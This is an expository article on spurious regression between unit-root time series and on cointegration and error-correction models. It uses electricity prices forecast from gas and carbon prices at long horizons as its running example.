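# Spurious regression with unit-root predictors at long forecast horizons, and why fuel prices stop helping

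## How power prices are forecast from fuel prices

A spurious regression is a regression between unrelated series that appears significant in standard tests. It arises easily when both series wander over time, as many prices do, and statisticians have studied the problem since 1926. The problem is harder to spot in electricity price forecasting because the series really are related. Power stations burn gas and coal, so fuel costs affect the price of power, and a regression on today's fuel prices forecasts tomorrow's power price well. When the same regression is used to forecast prices many months ahead, its coefficients become unstable and sometimes take the wrong sign, and the forecast is often worse than a plain average of past prices. This failure is partly due to chance resemblance between wandering series. Today's fuel price is also a weaker predictor of the fuel price on a distant date,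 and a few years of data contain very few non-overlapping one-year periods for estimating the relationship.

### The auction and the merit order

European producers and retailers trade power in the day-ahead market, an auction held the day before delivery. Bidding for Germany closes at noon (Lettner, El Ashhab et al., *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, 2026). For each delivery period, the auction sets one price per bidding zone, an area that usually follows national borders (Germany shares its zone with Luxembourg). All accepted bids in the zone receive that price (European Commission, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/1222*, 2015). Delivery periods were an hour long until EPEX SPOT, the exchange that runs the German auction, switched to quarter-hours for delivery from 1 October 2025 (EPEX SPOT, 2025). Older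 studies therefore use 24 prices a day, and newer ones may use 96.

The power price depends on the plants' running costs. A wind farm costs almost nothing to run for another hour, while the owner of a gas plant has to pay for gas and for carbon allowances, the permits that European power stations need for each tonne of CO2 they emit. The merit order is the ranking of all plants from lowest to highest running cost. The auction accepts plants in this order until supply meets demand, and the last plant needed sets the price for everyone.

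Gas influences power prices more than its share of output would suggest. Gas plants produced 16.7% of EU electricity in 2025, according to *When gas costs rule power prices* (Breitenfellner and Rossato, 2026), a policy brief from Austria's central bank. Yet gas plants set the price in about 40% of hours in Germany and almost 90% in Italy.

Power prices also depend on the weather. When the wind drops, the auction accepts bids from plants much further up the merit order, which raises the price. On 3 December 2026, when wind and sun were weak, the German daily average price was 558.05 EUR/MWh, the highest since autumn 2022, as Enkhardt reported in *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen* (2026).

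### One gas plant, two coefficients

The link between fuel prices and a regression is easiest to see in a market with a single gas plant, an example that Ghelasi and Ziel use in *From day-ahead to mid and long-term horizons with econometric electricity price forecasting* (2024). Leaving aside minor costs, the plant's running cost per MWh of electricity is

Running cost = Gas price / efficiency + CO2 price × emission factor / efficiency

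Take an efficiency of 0.5, so that half the energy in the gas comes out as electricity, and an emission factor of 0.2 tonnes of CO2 per MWh of gas. The plant then burns 2 MWh of gas for each MWh of electricity and emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2. With gas at 30 EUR/MWh and CO2 at 70 EUR per tonne, the running cost is

30/0.5 + 70 × 0.2/0.5 = 60 + 28 = 88 EUR/MWh

Since this plant always sets the price, the power price equals 2 × Gas + 0.4 × CO2. That is a regression equation whose coefficients an engineer could write down in advance. A statistician who had never seen a power station could recover the same 2 and 0.4 from a few years of price data. (The engineer's knowledge also supplies upper bounds for the coefficients, which become useful later.)

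The numbers are realistic. *Parametric and Generative Forecasts of EPEX Day-Ahead Energy Market Curves* (2026) assumes 2.4 MWh of gas per MWh of electricity, and *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) uses the same emission factor of 0.2. In a real market, however, the average effect of the gas price on the power price is smaller than 2, because other plants often set the power price. Breitenfellner and Rossato cite an estimate by Kosch and colleagues that a rise of 1 EUR in the gas price added between 0.2 and 1.4 EUR to the power price across 14 European countries around 2020. As a rough check, if a plant with a coefficient of 2 sets the price in 40% of hours and gas has no effect in the rest, the average effect is 0.8, which is within that range.

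Ravazzolo, Rossini and Viselli argue in *Power Play* (2026) that the relevant cost of gas is its current market price, even if a plant owner bought the gas months ago under a long-term contract, because the owner could sell it instead of burning it. Forecasters usually measure this price with futures. A futures contract fixes a price now for delivery at a set later date, and the front-month future is the contract for delivery in the next month. The European benchmark for gas is the Dutch TTF contract; coal, oil and carbon allowances have their own benchmarks.

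Gas prices tripled in 2026, according to Euronews' *European natural gas prices soar* (2026). Front-month TTF gas settled at 103.94 EUR/MWh on 30 October, as Kennedy reported in *TTF forensics* (2026). At that gas price, with CO2 still at 70 EUR, the example plant would cost about 236 EUR/MWh to run instead of 88.

### Random walks and unit roots

A stationary series has a mean, variance and autocorrelations (the correlations between its values at different dates) that do not change over time. It can jump about from day to day, but it keeps returning to the same range. Each value of a random walk is the previous value plus an unpredictable shock, so nothing pulls the series back to a fixed range.

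The table shows how the same five shocks affect one series of each kind, both starting at 30. In the stationary series, half of each day's distance from 30 carries over to the next day.

| Day | Shock | Random walk | Stationary series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | +2 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | −1 | 31 | 30 |
| 3 | +3 | 34 | 33 |
| 4 | −2 | 32 | 29.5 |
| 5 | +1 | 33 | 30.75 |

On day 5, the random walk is still 2 higher than it would have been without the first shock, while the stationary series is only 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 higher.

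The fraction of yesterday's deviation that survives, φ, is 0.5 in the last column and 1 in the random walk. When φ is 1, the equation that describes the series has a root equal to one, so econometricians say the series has a unit root. The term also covers any other series whose shocks never die out, so that it needs differencing to become stationary.

Differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous period. For the random walk in the table, the changes are +2, −1, +3, −2 and +1, which are the shocks, and these are stationary. But differencing also removes the level, so the differenced series is the same whether gas started at 30 or at 100.

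The usual way to check whether a price has a unit root is the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, which regresses each day's price change on the previous day's level and some earlier changes. The coefficient on the level is zero if the price has a unit root and negative if it is stationary, because high levels in a stationary series tend to come before falls. The test assumes a unit root and rejects that assumption only if the data show a clear enough tendency to return to a mean.

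Failing to reject a unit root is therefore weak evidence that the series has one. The pull toward the mean may just be too slow to show up in the sample. With φ = 0.99 on daily data, the series is stationary, but half of any shock remains after 69 days, and a year has only about 250 trading days. With one year of prices, it is hard to distinguish such a series from a random walk, but the two imply very different forecasts. Suppose gas stands at 100 and its long-run mean is 30. The forecast for 250 trading days ahead is 100 if φ is 1, and about 36 if φ is 0.99.

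Ghelasi and Ziel ran this test year by year on front-month futures for gas, coal, oil and carbon, and report that it fails to reject a unit root, though they add that its assumptions may not suit the data. They also cite the long-standing practice in finance of modelling traded prices as random walks, which is probably the better argument.

In the one-plant market, if gas follows a random walk, then the power price, 2 × Gas + 28, follows one too. Real power prices look less like a random walk. Kloster and Benth (2026), in *The fine structure of electricity price volatility*, list the features that set them apart from ordinary asset prices: they revert towards a mean, spike briefly, follow the seasons and can fall below zero. A real power price plausibly combines both patterns, so that after a windless day it drops back within days to a level that drifts with the cost of fuel.

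### The lagged regression

A forecaster who wants the power price h days from now can use only what is known today. The simplest approach is to regress the future price directly on today's predictors:

Price(t+h) = a + b × Gas(t) + c × CO2(t) + error(t+h)

Here t is the day the forecast is made and h is the horizon, the number of periods from t to the day being forecast. The forecaster fits this lagged regression separately for each horizon, so the coefficient b for tomorrow can differ from the coefficient b for next year. Ghelasi and Ziel start from a fuller version that adds coal and oil prices, recent power prices, weekdays, seasons, and day-ahead forecasts of demand and renewable output. They fit it for each hour of the day, at horizons from 1 to 360 days.

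Each fit uses an estimation window, the T most recent observations. Ghelasi and Ziel set T to 1,095 days, or three years, and move the window forward by one day after each forecast. Each row pairs a power price with fuel prices from h days earlier. At a horizon of 360 days, the newest row pairs today's power price with the gas price from 360 days earlier, and the oldest gas price in the window is about four years old.

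In the one-plant formula, the power price on the delivery day is 2 × Gas(t+h) + 0.4 × CO2(t+h), but the lagged regression uses Gas(t). If gas follows a random walk, the difference between Gas(t+h) and Gas(t) is the sum of all the shocks in between, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of shocks. With daily shocks of typically 1 EUR, the gap is around 1 EUR after one day, 5.5 EUR after 30 days and 19 EUR after 360. Because the formula multiplies the gas price by 2, the part of the power price that today's gas price misses grows from around 2 EUR to 11 and then to 38. The true coefficient on the delivery-day gas price is still 2 at every horizon.

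Actual gas prices can open such a gap much faster. According to Kennedy, TTF gas fell from 104 to 84 EUR/MWh in five days around the US midterm elections of November 2026. That fall cuts the example plant's running cost by 40 EUR/MWh.

Most studies compare forecasts by their root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. Errors of 10, −10 and 40 EUR give an RMSE of √(1,800/3), or about 24.5 EUR, whereas their average size is 20 EUR. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a few months of crisis prices can dominate an RMSE calculated over several years.

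An RMSE is hard to interpret without a simple benchmark. One benchmark is the no-change forecast, which equals the latest observed value. For a pure random walk, no other forecast has a lower expected RMSE, because future shocks are unpredictable. Power prices follow a weekly pattern, so Ghelasi and Ziel use the latest available price to forecast Tuesdays to Thursdays, and the latest price from the same weekday to forecast each of the other days. Their other benchmark is the average price for each weekday over the estimation window, which does not reflect current conditions.

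### A real cause and a worse forecast

Fuel prices still affect power prices at the long horizons where they stop improving forecasts. Ravazzolo and colleagues modelled daily power, fuel and carbon prices together with wind, solar and demand forecasts from January 2021 to September 2025, and split the errors in forecasting the power price according to the shocks behind them. For Germany, the model assumes that gas-price shocks account for none of the error one day ahead, because the auction clears before the day's gas price is known. At 30 weekdays ahead they account for 22% of it, and in Italy 61%. The German figure depends heavily on the period, falling to 12% for the energy crisis alone and 6% for the years after it, but in every one of these samples gas matters more at 30 weekdays than at one.

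These are shares of the forecast error, so they measure the effect of gas shocks that arrive after the forecast is made. Gas moves the distant power price largely through these later shocks, which today's gas price cannot reflect.

In the German data, regressions on lagged fuel prices did worse than the plain weekday average at horizons beyond six months. Including an input with a real causal effect on the power price can therefore make a distant forecast worse. This is surprising because, if today's gas price is a poor predictor of next year's power price, one might expect its coefficient to shrink towards zero and the forecast to settle near the average.

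## Nonsense correlations and why the usual tests fail, from 1926

Under ordinary regression theory, a poor predictor's coefficient should shrink towards zero because every observation brings new information. But each observation of a random walk mostly repeats the one before it. When both series in a regression are random walks, an unrelated predictor can receive a large coefficient that easily passes the standard tests, and this happens more often in longer samples. Statisticians described the problem in 1926 but did not explain it until sixty years later.

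### Yule's playing cards

Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England and the mortality rate both declined. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, pointed to the high correlation between them. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relation. Yule called this one "simply sheer nonsense", although an ingenious reader could have invented a reason for it (quoted in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, 2016).

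To find the cause, Yule shuffled playing cards to generate unrelated series of random numbers. He then computed correlations between the numbers themselves, between their running totals, and between running totals of those totals. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009), a review of the later literature, reports that the raw numbers had correlations near zero, the running totals often had large ones, and the totals of totals were most likely to have a correlation close to 1 in absolute value. A running total of random draws is a random walk, so Yule had produced nonsense correlations between unrelated random walks.

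Economists have since found less plausible examples. Hendry related the British price level to cumulative rainfall, and Plosser and Schwert explained 82% of the variation in log national income with cumulative sunspots. Both predictors are running totals, and summing alone was enough to give them unit roots.

A random walk stays above or below its average for long stretches, so even a long sample contains only a few large swings. It is not unusual for two unrelated walks to both end well above where they started, which usually makes their correlation positive, or for one to rise while the other falls, which usually makes it negative. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, proposes distinguishing the population correlation from the empirical one. The population correlation describes how the two series would vary together on a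 given date across many possible histories, and it is zero for independent walks. The empirical correlation is calculated from the one history that took place, and it does not approach zero as that history gets longer.

### One hundred pairs of random walks

Granger and Newbold (1974) complained in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, nearly fifty years after Yule, that economists were still publishing regressions with the same symptoms. One equation accounted for 99.7% of the variation in its dependent variable (R² = 0.997) but had a Durbin–Watson statistic of only 0.53. This statistic is the sum of the squared changes in the residuals from one period to the next, divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It is near 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and near 0 when each residual almost repeats the last. A value of 0.53 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73 between one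 residual and the next.

A formula from the statistician Maurice Kendall shows how persistence inflates correlations. Take two independent stationary series in which a fraction φ of each deviation carries over to the next period. Over T periods, the variance of their correlation is approximately

Variance = (1/T) × (1 + φ²) / (1 − φ²)

With 20 observations, the variance is 0.05 when φ = 0 and about 0.48 when φ = 0.9, which is roughly what two independent observations would give.

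The formula breaks down at φ = 1, so Granger and Newbold used simulation. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 periods long, regressed one walk in each pair on the other, and computed the t-statistic, which is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. Researchers usually call a coefficient significant at the 5% level if its t-statistic is larger than about 2 in absolute value.

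| Absolute t-statistic | Pairs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 23 |
| 2 to 4 | 24 |
| 4 to 6 | 26 |
| 6 to 8 | 13 |
| 8 to 10 | 6 |
| 10 to 12 | 6 |
| 12 to 16 | 2 |

If the test worked, about 95 pairs would be in the top row. The average absolute t-statistic was 4.5 instead of the 0.8 that theory predicts, so the usual formula understated the coefficient's standard error by a factor of about 5.6. To keep false findings to 5%, a researcher would need a critical value of 11.2 instead of 2.

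Granger and Newbold then regressed a random walk on up to five others, all independent of it and of each other, and repeated the regressions with the changes in each series.

| Unrelated predictors | False findings, levels | Average corrected R², levels | Average Durbin–Watson, levels | False findings, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 0.32 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 0.46 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 0.55 | 2% |
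| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 0.88 | 6% |

Each row rests on only 100 simulations, so the percentages are rough. McCallum (2010), in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, ran the one-predictor case 10,000 times and found 67% at the same length, so 76% is probably somewhat high. Even so, the table clearly shows that extra predictors raise both the fit and the number of false findings, while the Durbin–Watson statistic rises towards values that would normally look acceptable. This is a concern for power-price models, which often include gas, coal, oil and carbon prices together.

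### Differencing as a remedy

In the last column of the table, the rate of false findings stays between 2% and 10%, scattered around the intended 5%. Differencing leaves only the independent shocks of each random walk, so the standard test applies. Granger and Newbold therefore recommended differencing every variable that looks highly autocorrelated, until someone found a better procedure.

Their real-world example came from Sheppard, who had regressed UK consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income) for 1947 to 1962. In levels, the corrected R² was 0.99 and the Durbin–Watson statistic was 0.59. In changes, the corrected R² was −0.03 and the Durbin–Watson statistic was 2.21. (Corrected R² is adjusted down for the number of predictors, so it can fall below zero.) The 0.99 was no evidence that money affected consumption. The result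 in changes does not prove that money had no effect, because a slow effect could easily go unnoticed in only fifteen annual changes.

Granger and Newbold wrote that no rule suits every group of time series, and suggested building models in both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. Differencing fell short in one of their own simulations. When each series was a random walk plus independent noise, regressions in changes gave false findings 7% to 13% of the time, about twice the intended rate. Noise that raises one day's value disappears the next day, so a rise tends to be followed by a fall and the changes are autocorrelated. Power prices, with their brief weather spikes, are closer to this case than to a pure random walk.

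They also argued that differencing costs nothing, because a theory that holds for levels holds for changes too. In the one-plant market this is true of the coefficients:

Change in power price = 2 × change in gas price + 0.4 × change in CO2 price

Differencing discards information about the level, however. Suppose that fuel costs imply a power price of 88 EUR/MWh, but a windless day has pushed the actual price to 120. A regression in levels forecasts a return to 88. A regression in changes has no term for the gap of 32 EUR/MWh, so if fuel prices do not change, it forecasts 120 for every later day. Some econometricians resisted differencing for this reason, and the later theory of cointegration sets out when a model may keep the level.

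### Why more data makes it worse

Simulations with 50 observations leave open whether a longer sample would solve the problem. Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, proved that it makes the tests worse. The core of the argument is a count of how fast each part of the regression formula grows with the sample size T. The estimated slope of y on x is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

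where x̄ and ȳ are the sample averages.

The denominator is a sum of T squared distances from the average. A random walk's typical distance from its average grows with √T, so each squared distance is of order T and the sum is of order T². The numerator is a sum of T products, each also of order T. Random walks stay on one side of their averages for stretches that lengthen in proportion to the sample, so these products keep the same sign for long periods instead of largely cancelling, as they would with independent observations. Their sum is therefore also of order T².

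T cancels when one is divided by the other, so the slope converges to a random variable rather than to zero or any other fixed number, and each pair of walks produces its own slope. On a chart, a random walk of 10,000 steps looks just like one of 100 steps once the axes are rescaled, which gives some intuition for why a longer sample does not make the estimated slope more precise.

The slope's standard error equals the typical size of the residuals divided by √Σ(x − x̄)². Because x has no real connection with y, the residuals still wander, and their typical size grows in proportion to √T. The denominator grows in proportion to T, so the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, just as it would in a sound regression. Since the slope does not shrink, the t-statistic grows in proportion to √T.

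The corrected critical value of 11.2 therefore applies only to samples of 50. At the rate Phillips derived, the average absolute t-statistic would rise from 4.5 to about 21 in the 1,095-day window that Ghelasi and Ziel use, and the critical value would rise to about 52. A t-statistic of 20 on three years of daily data would be ordinary for two unrelated random walks. As a result, simulated rates of false findings rise with sample size. McCallum found 77% with 100 observations and 93% with 1,000, and Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, found 98% with 10,000.

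The same counting explains the odd pairing of high R² and low Durbin–Watson statistics in published work. R² is also a ratio of quantities that grow at the same rate, so it converges to a random variable between 0 and 1. The Durbin–Watson statistic is the sum of squared changes in the residuals divided by the sum of squared residuals. The squared changes keep a fixed typical size, so their sum is of order T, while the sum of squared residuals is of order T², and the statistic falls towards zero as T grows.

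A steady drift makes the problem worse. Ventosa-Santaulària's review reports Entorf's result that if two independent random walks each have a drift, the t-statistic grows in proportion to T and R² approaches 1. Marriages and mortality, both in long decline, were closer to this case than to Yule's cards.

An unstable slope estimate harms forecasts directly, so it matters even to forecasters who don't care about significance tests. Suppose an unrelated predictor gets a slope of 0.5 by chance and then rises by 20 EUR. The power-price forecast rises by 10 EUR for no reason, and next year's estimation window may give a slope of −0.3.

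### How widely the correlations spread

Yule's experiments showed that the correlation between unrelated random walks varies widely, but nobody derived its exact variance until 2017, when Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, found a limiting value of 0.240522, or a standard deviation of about 0.49. In their simulations with 10,000 observations, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. For independent observations the range would be about −0.02 to 0.02. In 2025, Ernst, Rogers and Zhou, in *Yule's "nonsense correlation"*, approximated the whole distribution and found it almost flat between −0.5 and 0.5, so a correlation of 0.5 is about as likely as a correlation of zero.

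Ernst, Rogers and Zhou also calculated the variance of the correlation for series that return slowly to a mean. Their calculations are useful for fuel prices because the Dickey–Fuller test often cannot tell whether φ is 1 or 0.99. With φ = 0.99 and three years of trading days, the variance falls between two of their cases, 0.115 and 0.076. The typical correlation between two such unrelated series is therefore about 0.3, compared with 0.49 for random walks and 0.04 for independent observations. So even if fuel prices are stationary with φ = 0.99, the problem shrinks by less than half.

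Fuel and power prices are related, and the same paper also covers related series. When the shocks to two random walks have a true correlation of 0.5, the correlation between their levels averages 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Zero is only about 1.1 standard deviations below that average, so two series with a real positive link will quite often have a negative correlation in levels. This is one way a fuel price can end up with the wrong sign.

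Rank correlations do not solve the problem, even though they use only the order of a series' values and ignore how far it has wandered. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, tested the two standard ones, Spearman's and Kendall's. Their limiting variances are 0.222 and 0.108, somewhat lower than Yule's but still far from zero. With 2,000 observations, the usual tests wrongly rejected independence about 94% of the time. Those tests treat a Spearman correlation above 0.044 as significant, but the right threshold for random walks is about 0.81.

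Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, did the same for distance correlation, a measure whose population value is zero only if two variables have no relationship, linear or not. Between independent random walks it averaged about 0.5 at every sample size from 50 to 5,000. Researchers often judge such a measure with a permutation test, which shuffles the dates of one series many times and recalculates the measure each time. Shuffling destroys the slow swings that produced the association, so the test compares the original value with values from a series that no longer wanders. Zhu and Xie proved that the probability of this test wrongly rejecting independence approaches one as the sample grows.

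### McCallum's objection

McCallum argued that the alarm over spurious regressions is misplaced because they come with a clear warning. In his simulations, the Durbin–Watson statistic was below 1 in 99.5% of the regressions with 50 observations and in all of the longer ones. He wrote that a competent researcher would then re-estimate with a correction for autocorrelated errors. When he did so, the rate of false findings fell to 8.8% with 50 observations, 6.6% with 100 and 5.3% with 1,000.

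Cochrane and Orcutt's classic 1949 correction estimates the fraction r of each residual that carries over to the next period, then regresses y(t) − r × y(t−1) on x(t) − r × x(t−1). This is a regression in levels when r = 0 and in changes when r = 1. McCallum used a software routine based on the same model of the errors. Unrelated random walks leave residuals with r close to 1, so in this case his remedy is nearly the same as Granger and Newbold's, but his doesn't require the researcher to decide beforehand whether the series have unit roots. For stationary series with φ = 0.8, it reduced false findings from about 35% to between 5% and 6%.

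That advantage matters because spurious regressions also occur when φ is below 1. Granger, Hyung and Jeon found false relations between independent stationary series about 30% of the time with φ = 0.75 and 52% with φ = 0.9, whatever the sample size. Their formula for the limiting distribution gives about 84% for φ = 0.99. They dismissed the Cochrane–Orcutt correction as patchwork and preferred to add lagged values of both variables to the regression, but McCallum's figures suggest that the correction works well for simple series of this kind.

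A more popular but less effective repair is to keep the regression in levels and adjust only the standard errors, usually with the Newey-West method, which allows for correlation between residuals a few periods apart. Granger, Hyung and Jeon allowed for correlation up to 4 periods apart with 100 observations and up to 12 with 10,000. Shocks to a random walk last much longer than that, and the rate of false findings between random walks rose from 62% to 92.5% as the sample grew.

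In McCallum's own results, the simple correction still produced false findings 13% to 17% of the time for random walks with added noise. Adding a term for the noise lowered the rate to 8% with 100 observations and 5% with 1,000. In a footnote, he conceded that he had not shown that every spurious regression leaves autocorrelated residuals.

Long-memory series are a counterexample. Their shocks fade, but much more slowly than the constant fraction φ per period would imply. Ventosa-Santaulària's review describes work by Tsay and Chung on independent series of this kind. Even when both series are stationary, the t-statistic can grow without limit while the Durbin–Watson statistic stays away from zero, so the warning McCallum relied on may be missing. These stationary series can be the changes in more persistent ones, so differencing does not always remove the false relation either.

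Ventosa-Santaulària, Vera-Valdés and Martínez-Olmos (2016), in *A comment on 'Resolving spurious regressions and serially correlated errors'*, simulated several harder cases. They compared a regression in levels with one in changes and one in levels that includes the previous value of the dependent variable. The table gives the rates of false findings for each regression with 1,000 observations.

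| Independent series | Levels | Changes | Levels with previous value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long memory | 81% | 10% | 12% |
| Unit roots with drift and autocorrelated changes | 100% | 27% | 40% |
| Unit roots with drift and a break in trend | 100% | 35% | 100% |

Differencing reduces false findings in every row, but in two rows their rate is still more than five times the intended one. For plain random walks without drift, including the previous value gave false findings 17% of the time at the usual critical value of about 2, and about 5% of the time at a corrected value of about 2.7.

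These simulations do not test McCallum's correction. Ventosa-Santaulària and colleagues instead cite a 2012 reply by Martínez-Rivera and Ventosa-Santaulària, which gave evidence that the correction does not always work. A defender of McCallum could also answer the second row of the table by correcting the regression in changes for its remaining autocorrelation. The case with breaks is harder to answer. Both trends change slope halfway through the sample, much as many prices might change course in the same month during an energy crisis. Whether the resulting relation is spurious is partly a matter of definition, since the series share a break date, but it helps a forecaster only if the next break also hits both series together.

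McCallum is largely right about significance tests on simple series, where a careful researcher can avoid most false findings. But power and fuel prices over the past decade are more complicated, with a crisis in the middle of the period.

### Regressions as descriptions of the past

Phillips (1998) later questioned the word "spurious" in *New Tools for Understanding Spurious Regressions*. A random path over a fixed period can be written as a sum of smooth curves, such as sine waves, with random weights. Phillips showed that the paths of other, independent random walks can replace the smooth curves, and that a regression with enough of them can reproduce any continuous path as closely as one likes. On this view the large t-statistics are correct, because the predictors do account for part of the path that the series took. Ventosa-Santaulària reports that Phillips compares the trend terms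 in a regression to a system of coordinates for describing how a series moved over time.

This is a fair defence of the regression as a description, and it also explains why a good fit in levels is weak evidence of forecasting ability. The weights are fitted to one stretch of history. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, five unrelated random walks accounted for an average of 59% of the variation in a sixth, though none of them contained any information about its next shock.

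## Cointegration, the case in which levels can be used

Suppose that the power price in the one-plant market is 2 × Gas + 28 plus a weather effect that fades within days. Power and gas prices then both have unit roots, and a regression of one on the other in levels has a high R², as it might for two unrelated random walks. But here the residuals are stationary, because subtracting 2 × Gas + 28 from the power price leaves only the weather effect. If the two prices were unrelated random walks, the residuals would be nonstationary for any coefficient on gas.

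Series with unit roots are cointegrated if some combination of them is stationary. A regression in levels then estimates a real relation between them, and a model that uses only changes discards useful information.

### How Granger came to the idea

*Clive W.J. Granger and Cointegration* (Castle and Hendry, 2016) reports that Clive Granger discovered cointegration while trying to prove that it could not exist. Granger and Newbold had advised economists to difference their data. David Hendry replied in 1977 that economists could easily avoid nonsense regressions without differencing by including past values of the variables. Hendry's preferred models followed a 1964 study by Denis Sargan, in which changes in UK wages depended partly on how far real wages were from a target level. Granger believed that a combination of two wandering series must also wander, which would have made such models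 meaningless. When he tried to prove this, he instead found the conditions under which the wandering cancels out.

In his first analysis, published in 1981, Granger considered whether the two sides of an equation can match. The daily change in the power price is stationary. If the level of gas appears alone on the other side with a non-zero coefficient, that side is non-stationary and the equation cannot hold. It can hold if the levels of power and gas appear together in a stationary combination.

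*Co-Integration and Error Correction* (Engle and Granger, 1987) supplied a test for such combinations in data, which the 1981 paper lacked, and a simple way to estimate the model.

### The two-step method

The first step is an ordinary regression in levels, with all prices from the same day:

Power(t) = a + b × Gas(t) + c × CO2(t) + u(t)

This is the kind of regression Granger and Newbold warned about, and its t-statistics are still misleading. Engle and Granger used only its coefficients and residuals, u(t).

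To test for cointegration, the researcher applies the augmented Dickey–Fuller test to the residuals. The null hypothesis is that the residuals have a unit root, which would mean that the series are not cointegrated. The usual critical values are too lenient because least squares makes the residuals as small as possible, so even unrelated random walks leave residuals that look somewhat stationary. For two series and 100 observations, Engle and Granger put the 5% critical value at 3.17 in absolute value, compared with about 2.9 for an ordinary series. Each further predictor raises the critical value again, because it gives least squares another coefficient to fit.

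Their examples show why the residuals matter more than the fit. In quarterly US data from 1947 to 1981, a regression of consumption on income had an R² of 0.99, a t-statistic of 123 and a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.465. Those are symptoms of a spurious regression, yet the residual test found cointegration. The test statistic was borderline, at 3.1, when the test included four lagged changes, and clear, at 4.3, without them. US wages and consumer prices also rose together for three decades, but their test statistics were far from the critical value.

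A failure to find cointegration is weak evidence against it. In Engle and Granger's simulations of two cointegrated series, with 100 observations and a tenth of each deviation closing per period, the augmented test detected the relation in only 11% of samples, rising to 31% when a fifth closed per period. In a second set of simulations with more complicated dynamics, the rates were 61% and 90%, so the test's power depends heavily on the type of data.

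### The error-correction model

In the second step, the researcher uses the residual from the previous day to help explain today's change in the power price. For the one-plant market, the error-correction model is

Change in Power(t) = d × change in Gas(t) + e × change in CO2(t) − g × [Power(t−1) − 2 × Gas(t−1) − 0.4 × CO2(t−1)] + error(t)

The term in brackets is the gap between yesterday's power price and the level that fuel costs imply, and g is the fraction of that gap that closes each day. Every term is stationary, so ordinary standard errors are valid in this step. A regression in changes alone sets g to zero.

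Suppose g = 0.05, the fuel-implied level is 88 EUR/MWh, and the power price is 20 EUR above it. If fuel prices stay the same and no new shocks arrive, the gap shrinks by 1 EUR on the first day and 0.95 EUR on the second. After n days, the gap is 20 × 0.95ⁿ EUR.

| Days ahead | Remaining gap | Error-correction forecast | Forecast from changes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 108.0 | 108 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 107.0 | 108 |
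| 10 | 12.0 | 100.0 | 108 |
| 30 | 4.3 | 92.3 | 108 |
| 60 | 0.9 | 88.9 | 108 |

Half the gap closes in about 13.5 days.

The coefficient d measures the same-day effect of gas on the power price, while the 2 in the bracket measures the eventual effect. Suppose only half of a change in gas costs reaches the power price on the same day, so that d = 1. If gas rises from 30 to 40 EUR, the fuel-implied level rises from 88 to 108 EUR, but power rises only from 88 to 98 EUR that day. The remaining 10 EUR gap then shrinks by 5% per day. A regression in changes would estimate a gas coefficient of 1 and miss half of the eventual effect.

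Engle and Granger warned that when two series are cointegrated, neither a regression in first differences nor a Cochrane–Orcutt correction reliably estimates the long-run coefficient, however long the sample. McCallum's remedy for spurious regression can therefore give a wrong answer when the series are cointegrated.

Cointegration also requires at least one of the series to respond to the gap. In the US example, consumption closed about 14% of the gap per quarter, while income showed no significant response. For power and gas, the power price probably makes most of the adjustment, since a windless week in Germany has little effect on the European gas price.

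### Fast convergence and slow bias

When series are cointegrated, the slope in the first-step regression converges on the true value unusually quickly. The counting argument that Phillips used for unrelated walks explains why. The error in the estimated slope is

b − true slope = Σ(x − x̄)u / Σ(x − x̄)²

In a spurious regression, the sum of the products of x and u and the sum of squares of x are both of order T², so their ratio, the error in the estimated slope, does not shrink as T grows. Under cointegration, u keeps changing sign while x stays on one side of its average for long stretches, so the products largely cancel and their sum is only of order T. The slope error then shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T in an ordinary regression, so four times as much data cuts it to a quarter instead of a half.

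Because convergence is this fast, the fuel coefficients still approach their true values when the first step leaves out wind, demand and the delayed response to gas. This does not hold for stationary predictors such as wind, whose coefficients need an ordinary, properly specified regression.

But the 1/T rate describes very long samples. Banerjee, Dolado and colleagues (1986), in *Exploring Equilibrium Relationships in Econometrics through Static Models*, simulated cointegrated series with a true slope of −2. In one of their harder cases, a tenth of each deviation closed per period, and the average bias was 0.589 with 33 observations, so the average estimate was about −1.4. At a 1/T rate, doubling the sample would have halved the bias to about 0.29, but it fell only to 0.468.

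Banerjee and colleagues then compared this method with estimating the long-run slope and the adjustment together in one error-correction equation. With a true slope of 1 and a tenth of the gap closing each period, the first-step regression underestimated the slope by about 0.1 with 66 observations and by 0.03 or more with 199. The single-equation estimate was off by at most about 0.01.

It also made cointegration easier to detect. With 66 observations, a Durbin–Watson test on the first-step residuals detected cointegration in 11% to 17% of samples. A t-test on the adjustment coefficient detected it in 46% to 93%, but had the advantage of using the correct slope. When the slope also had to be estimated, the usual critical value produced false findings in 13.5% to 21.5% of samples without cointegration. *Distributions of Error Correction Tests for Cointegration* (Ericsson and MacKinnon, 1999)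 later provided suitable critical values, which depend on the sample size and the number of variables.

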